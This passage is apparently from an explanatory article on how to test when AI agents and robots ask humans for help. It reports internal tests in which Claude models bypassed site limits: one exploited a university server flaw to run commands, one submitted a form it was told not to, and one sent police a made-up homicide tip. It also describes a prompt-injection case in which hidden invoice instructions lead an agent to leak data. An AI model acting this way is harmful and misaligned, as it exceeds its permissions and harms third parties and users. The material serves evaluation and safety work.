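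The 17% is also uncertain because it is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems. But human review is only better if it is careful, and in Anthropic's later study, most of the 1,053 testers approved a planted dangerous command.

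The two limits on refusals respond to different patterns. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen by chance about once in 16 million sets of three actions, so a run of refusals usually means the agent keeps trying something similar. Twenty false alarms would build up over about 5,000 harmless actions, so a long session can bring in the user even when no action was dangerous. Neither limit helps if the check allows a dangerous action on the first try.

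### How often agents stop, and when they don't

A coding agent can also stop on its own. In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often as tasks became harder, and more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic uses "more than twice as often" for two different comparisons in its study. According to the main text, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the summary, which CFA UK reproduces, the agent asked for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, reports on its blog that the agent asked in 16.4% of turns on those tasks and users interrupted in 7.1%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

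The agent's most common reasons for stopping were:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| **To offer a choice between approaches** | 35% |
| **To gather diagnostic information or test results** | 21% |
| **To clarify a vague or incomplete request** | 13% |
| **To ask for missing passwords or access** | 12% |
| **To get approval before acting** | 11% |

Only the last reason is directly about permission, though offering a choice between approaches can also prevent harm. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and the product's settings affect when the agent stops. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

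New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also have set harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

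These figures cover only the times an agent stopped, not the times it should have stopped but didn't. Anthropic described some of those in October 2026, in a report on its models' behaviour during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most cases involved what the company calls persistence, in which a model that couldn't finish a task as given worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

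When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, a model found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of an online form but submitted it several times, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page. In a separate task, the same model sent a police department a made-up tip about a homicide. It had been told not to log in or share personal information but had no instructions about submitting forms.

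Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. The police department marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic didn't discover it for more than two months.

The triggers described so far would have missed some of these cases. The model that ran commands on the server was right that its method would work, so a measure of its chance of success would have given no warning. A count of failed attempts wouldn't have reached its limit either, because the workaround succeeded. The model that expected another confirmation page was confident but wrong about what its action would do. Sorting actions by what they could do is more promising, since running commands on someone else's server and submitting a real form would both trigger a check.

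Search Engine Journal adds that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, which is when asking the user would have helped most. Training may have taught the models not to ask. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that rewarded models for getting around the limits of their tools. If an agent is rewarded only for finishing, and it can finish an impossible task only by breaking a rule, it gets no reward for stopping to ask. A designer could include impossible tasks in training and reward the agent for reporting that it can't complete them.

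Anthropic also cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations and added tools that detect and block such actions. The tools blocked every reported case in tests, but those were the cases the company already knew about.

### Harmless steps that add up

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. Taking the padding off an empty shelf is harmless, and so is putting a vase on a padded shelf, but a robot arm that removes the padding and then puts the vase on the bare shelf puts the vase at risk.

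*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent later asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and allowed the agent to send files, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

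One safeguard is to record where each file came from. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent read to make it. Before the agent sends a file, the system compares that history with the user's original instructions and classes the action as allowed, forbidden or unknown. The system must also consider how the agent made the file, because sources alone can't distinguish a legitimate file of invoice totals from a copy of the invoice rows.

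The approval screen then shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that this action would send the auditor an attachment built from raw invoice rows. It doesn't include a recommendation on whether to approve. The person can check the statement by opening the records behind it.

Hossain and colleagues compared this screen with three others. Each of 80 volunteers used one screen to judge six safe and six unsafe requests:

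| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A short description** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| **The exact action** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| **The action, the user's restriction and a full log** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| **The same facts, with the combined effect stated** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

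Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. When the violation depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. A single sentence may not be enough to explain a file that passed through several others.

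Both of the more detailed screens took at least twice as long to read as the short description, so a system that used them for every action would soon tire its users. They are better suited to the few actions that send, share or delete something. Approving a plan at the start doesn't replace them, because the user can't inspect files the agent hasn't made yet.

The statement on the screen also has to be right. In a separate test without people, the tracking system detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a person who relied on the screen alone would have had no warning about the rest. When the system blocked every action it classed as forbidden or unknown, one agent's share of unsafe runs fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

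## Testing whether the agent asks at the right times

An agent can finish most of its tasks and still ask for help at the wrong moments, so an assessor has to test its requests separately. The test can follow these steps:

1. Decide which outcomes count as catastrophes, and how late a request can come and still be useful.
2. Run the agent on a set of tasks with its own trigger, then run the same tasks with simpler rules for asking.
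3. Repeat the runs at several thresholds.
4. Repeat them in conditions the agent didn't meet in training.
5. Stage hazards, and work out which failure rates the results can rule out.

### What to record

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| **Task success** | Tasks completed alone, and tasks completed with help |
| **Catastrophes** | Their number, and the number of trials |
| **Missed requests** | Cases that needed help where the agent didn't ask in time |
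| **False requests** | Requests where the agent would have acted well alone |
| **Timing** | How long before the last useful moment the request came |
| **Human control** | Steps the person controlled, as a share of all steps |
| **Human time** | Minutes spent answering, switching tasks, watching and standing by |

The assessor should state what each percentage is a share of. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) separates the share of successful actions that people corrected from the share of corrections that were unnecessary. The two shares can differ greatly when danger is rare.

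Suppose three systems each carry 1,000 pieces, and 40 of the carries would go badly without help. A carry takes 30 seconds. With systems A and B, the owner does other work and needs 60 seconds to turn their attention to the arm before carrying the piece. With system C, the owner watches every carry and takes over when it seems necessary.

| System | Carries under human control | Bad carries missed | Needless interventions | Owner's time |
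|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.5% | 30 of 40 | 5 | 23 minutes |
| **B** | 9% | 4 of 40 | 54 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| **C** | 4.5% | 2 of 40 | 7 | 8 hours 20 minutes |

System A has the best intervention rate because it does not ask for help on three-quarters of the carries that needed it. System C seems to need half as much human work as System B, but only if the assessor leaves out the time people spend watching. The 0.77% rate of human control reported for UniIntervene++ also leaves out standby time. In *Mulligan* (2026), people controlled a similar share of steps under two training methods, but the resulting robots had different success rates.

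The share of steps also doesn't show how often the person had to switch tasks. A hundred takeovers of one second and one takeover of 100 seconds give the same share, so *I3L* (2026) also reports the number of takeovers and their duration. *Easy-IIL* (2026) adds a questionnaire about the person's effort, frustration and time pressure.

The assessor needs a deadline to judge timing. *PREFAIL* (2026), which predicts failures when a robot lifts and places objects, counts a correct alarm as an error if it comes after the last moment when action would help. If the teacher is a person, the deadline has to allow for their response time. If a vase will slip after 10 seconds and the owner needs 6 seconds to reach it, any request after the first 4 seconds is too late.

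### Working out whether help was needed

When a human takes over, the assessor can't see what the agent would have done alone. In a simulator, however, the assessor can save the task at that point and continue it both with and without help. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) ran 128,340 such continuations of simulated robot tasks. The robot either carried on or first made a scripted recovery movement, such as letting go of the object and backing away.

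A moment counted as recoverable if the robot had at least an even chance of finishing the task from there. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 contained a recoverable moment if the robot had to carry on by itself, but 34 did if it could also use the script. How late the robot can ask for help therefore depends on what help is available, and results from a test with a skilled operator may not apply well to an owner who has never used the controls.

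An accurate alarm can still do more harm than good. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) cites a failure predictor for a language model that scored 0.94 at telling failing runs from successful ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Acting on its alarms lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points because the interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate how many false alarms a system can afford when each alarm stops the attempt and starts a new one. For a detector that catches every failure, the highest worthwhile false-alarm rate is

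f = p / (1 − p) × S / F

p is the share of attempts that would fail, S is the saving from stopping one early, and F is the loss from a false alarm. f is about 2.2% when 5% of attempts would fail, S is half the loss from a restart, and F is 1.2 times that loss. In the main tests, the break-even false-alarm rate was only 2.0% to 3.3%, even for a detector that noticed every failure immediately. But these failures wasted only time. If stopping a bad carry also saves a $500 vase, S is far larger and the owner can accept many more false alarms.

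*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) recommends a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without intervention. If intervening fixes a share r of failing tasks but causes a share d of successful ones to fail, it raises the success rate only when the agent would otherwise fail more than d / (r + d) of the time. If r is 30% and d is 10%, the failure rate must be above 25%. A pilot gives only a rough answer, since 100 tasks with a 10% failure rate contain about ten failures from which to estimate r.

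### Four rules to compare with the trigger

| Rule | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| **Never ask** | Whether the requests help at all |
| **Always ask** | How well the teacher does without the agent |
| **Ask at random, equally often** | Whether the trigger chooses better moments than chance |
| **Ask with perfect hindsight** | How much a better trigger could still gain |

Tests of when an agent asks for help often omit a comparison with asking at random, although any extra help from a better teacher may improve results. Chen included this comparison in a test where a weak robot program could hand control to a stronger one. Using a trigger to decide when to switch rescued 10.1% of the attempts the weak program would have lost, while switching at random rescued 5.1% with the same limit on the stronger program's use. The timing therefore mattered, but most failures remained even with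 the trigger, and the helper was a program that could take over without delay rather than a human.

For language-model agents, an assessor can approximate perfect hindsight by supplying every missing fact at the start. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent could question a simulated person, which answered only questions about a real gap. Each figure gives the range across four models released by early 2026, with three attempts at each task:

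| Task | Success with all the facts | Success when the agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | 86–91% | 5–39% |
| **Programming** | 67–85% | 1–9% |

The researchers selected tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so the low scores don't predict everyday performance. They show that the agents could do most of the work but didn't find out what they were missing. The gaps also appeared only as the agent worked. When one model could read the database task but not explore the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, down from 61%. A test that puts every ambiguity in the opening instruction wouldn't measure this difficulty.

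The benchmark scores questions by combining *precision*, the share of questions that were relevant, with *recall*, the share of gaps the agent resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. The low score discourages needless questions, but the formula gives precision and recall equal weight. If a missed request could break a vase and an unnecessary one takes a few seconds, the assessor should report the two errors separately and weight them by the damage or delay they cause.

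### Comparing curves instead of single thresholds

Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks with one trigger, making 100 requests for help, and 86% with another, making 40. These results don't show which trigger is better, because the agent might complete 93% with the second trigger at a threshold low enough to produce 100 requests. The assessor should run each trigger at many thresholds and plot the success rate against the number of requests. A trigger is better over the range where its curve is higher. Catastrophes need their own plot, since a few of them hardly change the average success rate.

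*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tests alarms based on two warning signs, unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. An alarm that required both signs caught 91% of failures with relatively few false alarms. An alarm triggered by either sign caught more failures, and caught them earlier, but raised more false alarms. The paper suggests using either sign where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive items.

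### An agent that has learned the wrong goal

A trigger may work well in familiar conditions and fail when they change. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a video game where the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and ran on to the right-hand wall. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but not in the test, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

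Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask a second program, trained on the changed game, which move to make next. They tried five triggers for asking based on the agent's confidence in its action and two based on a detector of unusual observations. They set the thresholds from scores recorded in the original game and ran each test on 1,000 levels.

Every trigger did better than never asking, but the confidence triggers usually fired at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. They rarely fired when the agent met the coin in an unexpected place. Asking at random did significantly better than the confidence triggers and about as well as the detectors, probably because some of the random requests came early enough to prevent the mistake. An assessor who compared the triggers only with never asking would have approved some triggers with bad timing.

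Trinh and colleagues then trained two triggers on the changed game to see what a well-informed trigger could achieve. Both did far better than the other triggers and beat the helper playing alone. With the trigger based on the game's image, the agent asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. With the trigger based only on the agent's internal representation, the agent asked mostly near ledges, where coins often lay, and asked less when a coin was visible. This suggests that the agent's network had no representation of the coin, so a trigger that relied on that network couldn't detect that the coin had moved.

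Related work tests agents for wrong goals without letting them ask for help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores agents on the suspected wrong goal, to check that they aren't simply incompetent. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from over 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 changed environments, to predict which goals they will pursue.

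An assessor can combine this approach with a test of whether the agent asks for help. If the padded shelf was always on the left in training, the arm may have learned to put vases on the left. The assessor can move the padding to the right and check whether the arm asks before it puts a plastic vase on the bare left shelf.

### Asking an unfamiliar expert in unfamiliar tasks

Danesh and colleagues extended the CoinRun work to 19 environments and compared 23 methods. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (Yield and Request Control), lets the agent ask an expert only in the unfamiliar test tasks. For example, a door-and-key puzzle grows from a 5 × 5 grid to 8 × 8, and video games become harder. At every step, a rule determines whether the agent or the expert acts.

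The benchmark subtracts a charge from the reward for each step the expert controls:

score = task reward − α × average expert reward per step

If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, it averages 0.2 points per step, so with α at 0.5, each step of help deducts 0.1 points. The benchmark varies α from 0 to 1 and combines the results, so a method can't win by doing well at only one value of α.

The designer has to choose a threshold for asking for help before the expert or the new tasks are available. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the test on the training tasks, with an undertrained copy of the agent asking for help and the fully trained agent acting as the expert. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the researchers left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable undertrained copy, so the simulation may work less well in other environments.

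The methods included several confidence scores, a detector of unusual inputs and random asking at a tuned rate. No method performed best in more than three environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. The methods also fell short of the near-ideal rule, which had trained with the expert and the test tasks. To find out why, the researchers replaced one part of a method at a time. Using candidate rules from the near-ideal rule's training improved results substantially in 10 environments. Selecting better among the original candidates made little difference in most of them, so tuning a threshold more carefully would not have closed the gap.

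As in CoinRun, the near-ideal rules generally did better across 15 environments when they could see the environment directly than when they relied only on the agent's internal signals. All the experts were programs, and the tests measured task reward rather than lasting damage, so the benchmark can show that a trigger for asking is poor but not that it is safe for people.

### How little a clean record proves

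If each trial has a chance p of catastrophe, the chance of n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on p, with 95% confidence, of about

3 / n

| Trials without a catastrophe | Upper limit on the rate | Time at 30 seconds per carry |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 3% | 50 minutes |
| **1,000** | 0.3% | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| **30,000** | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 250 hours |

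A single catastrophe during the test raises the number of trials needed for the last row to about 47,000. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because an arm that makes 50 carries a day would have almost two catastrophes a year.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Carrying ten vases 3,000 times each in one kitchen gives much less evidence about other vases and kitchens than 30,000 trials with different vases in different kitchens. A software update can change the failure rate, so the earlier trials may no longer count.

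The sample size for missed requests is the number of cases that needed help. If 20 of 10,000 carries in ordinary use are dangerous and the arm asks for help in all 20, it could still miss up to 14% of such cases. Real-robot tests are often this small. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor caught 8 of 11 failures on a stove task and gave one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. With so few failures, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 39% to 94%. The monitor typically fired two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, which would leave a person busy with other work little time to respond.

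### Simulation, staged hazards and near misses

A simulator can run thousands of trials without damaging anything real, but its results may not carry over to a real robot. With equally small samples, a monitor in the stove study scored 0.86 to 1.00 at telling failures from successes in simulation, but 0.70 and 0.60 on two real tasks. The operator had stopped failing attempts early in the real tasks, so those recordings contained much less of each failure.

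Teegavarapu and colleagues found that real people tend to step in when the robot stalls and often correct it poorly, so simulated people need to be checked against real ones. Jiang and colleagues simulated users with different levels of skill before testing their alerts with people. The alerts gave novices better support without making experts perform worse. Testing only experts would not have shown this difference.

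By staging hazards, an assessor can test many dangerous cases without waiting for them to occur. The assessor could give the arm weighted plastic vases with cracks, or loosen its grip slightly, and record whether it asks for help in time. If it asks in all 300 trials of one hazard, its rate of missed requests for that hazard is probably below 1%. If the hazard arises in one carry in 500, the arm will then miss a request for it in fewer than one in 50,000 carries. Showing this through ordinary use would take about 150,000 carries without a missed request. The calculation needs a reliable estimate of how often the hazard arises, and it covers only hazards the assessor thought to stage.

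Records of near misses, events that could have caused damage but didn't, can reveal some of the others. Examples are a vase that slipped but stayed in the gripper, or a takeover just before a collision. Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. If slips rise from 10 to 30 per 1,000 carries after an update, the owner can stop the arm before it breaks anything.

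If one slip in 20 ends in a drop, 10 slips per 1,000 carries imply about one drop per 2,000 carries. But the share of slips that end in a drop may differ between mugs and vases, and an update can change it. The log also includes only what the sensors detected or the owner noticed. If the arm swings a vase too fast but keeps its grip, no slip is recorded, so the assessor should also review a random sample of carries that seemed to go well.
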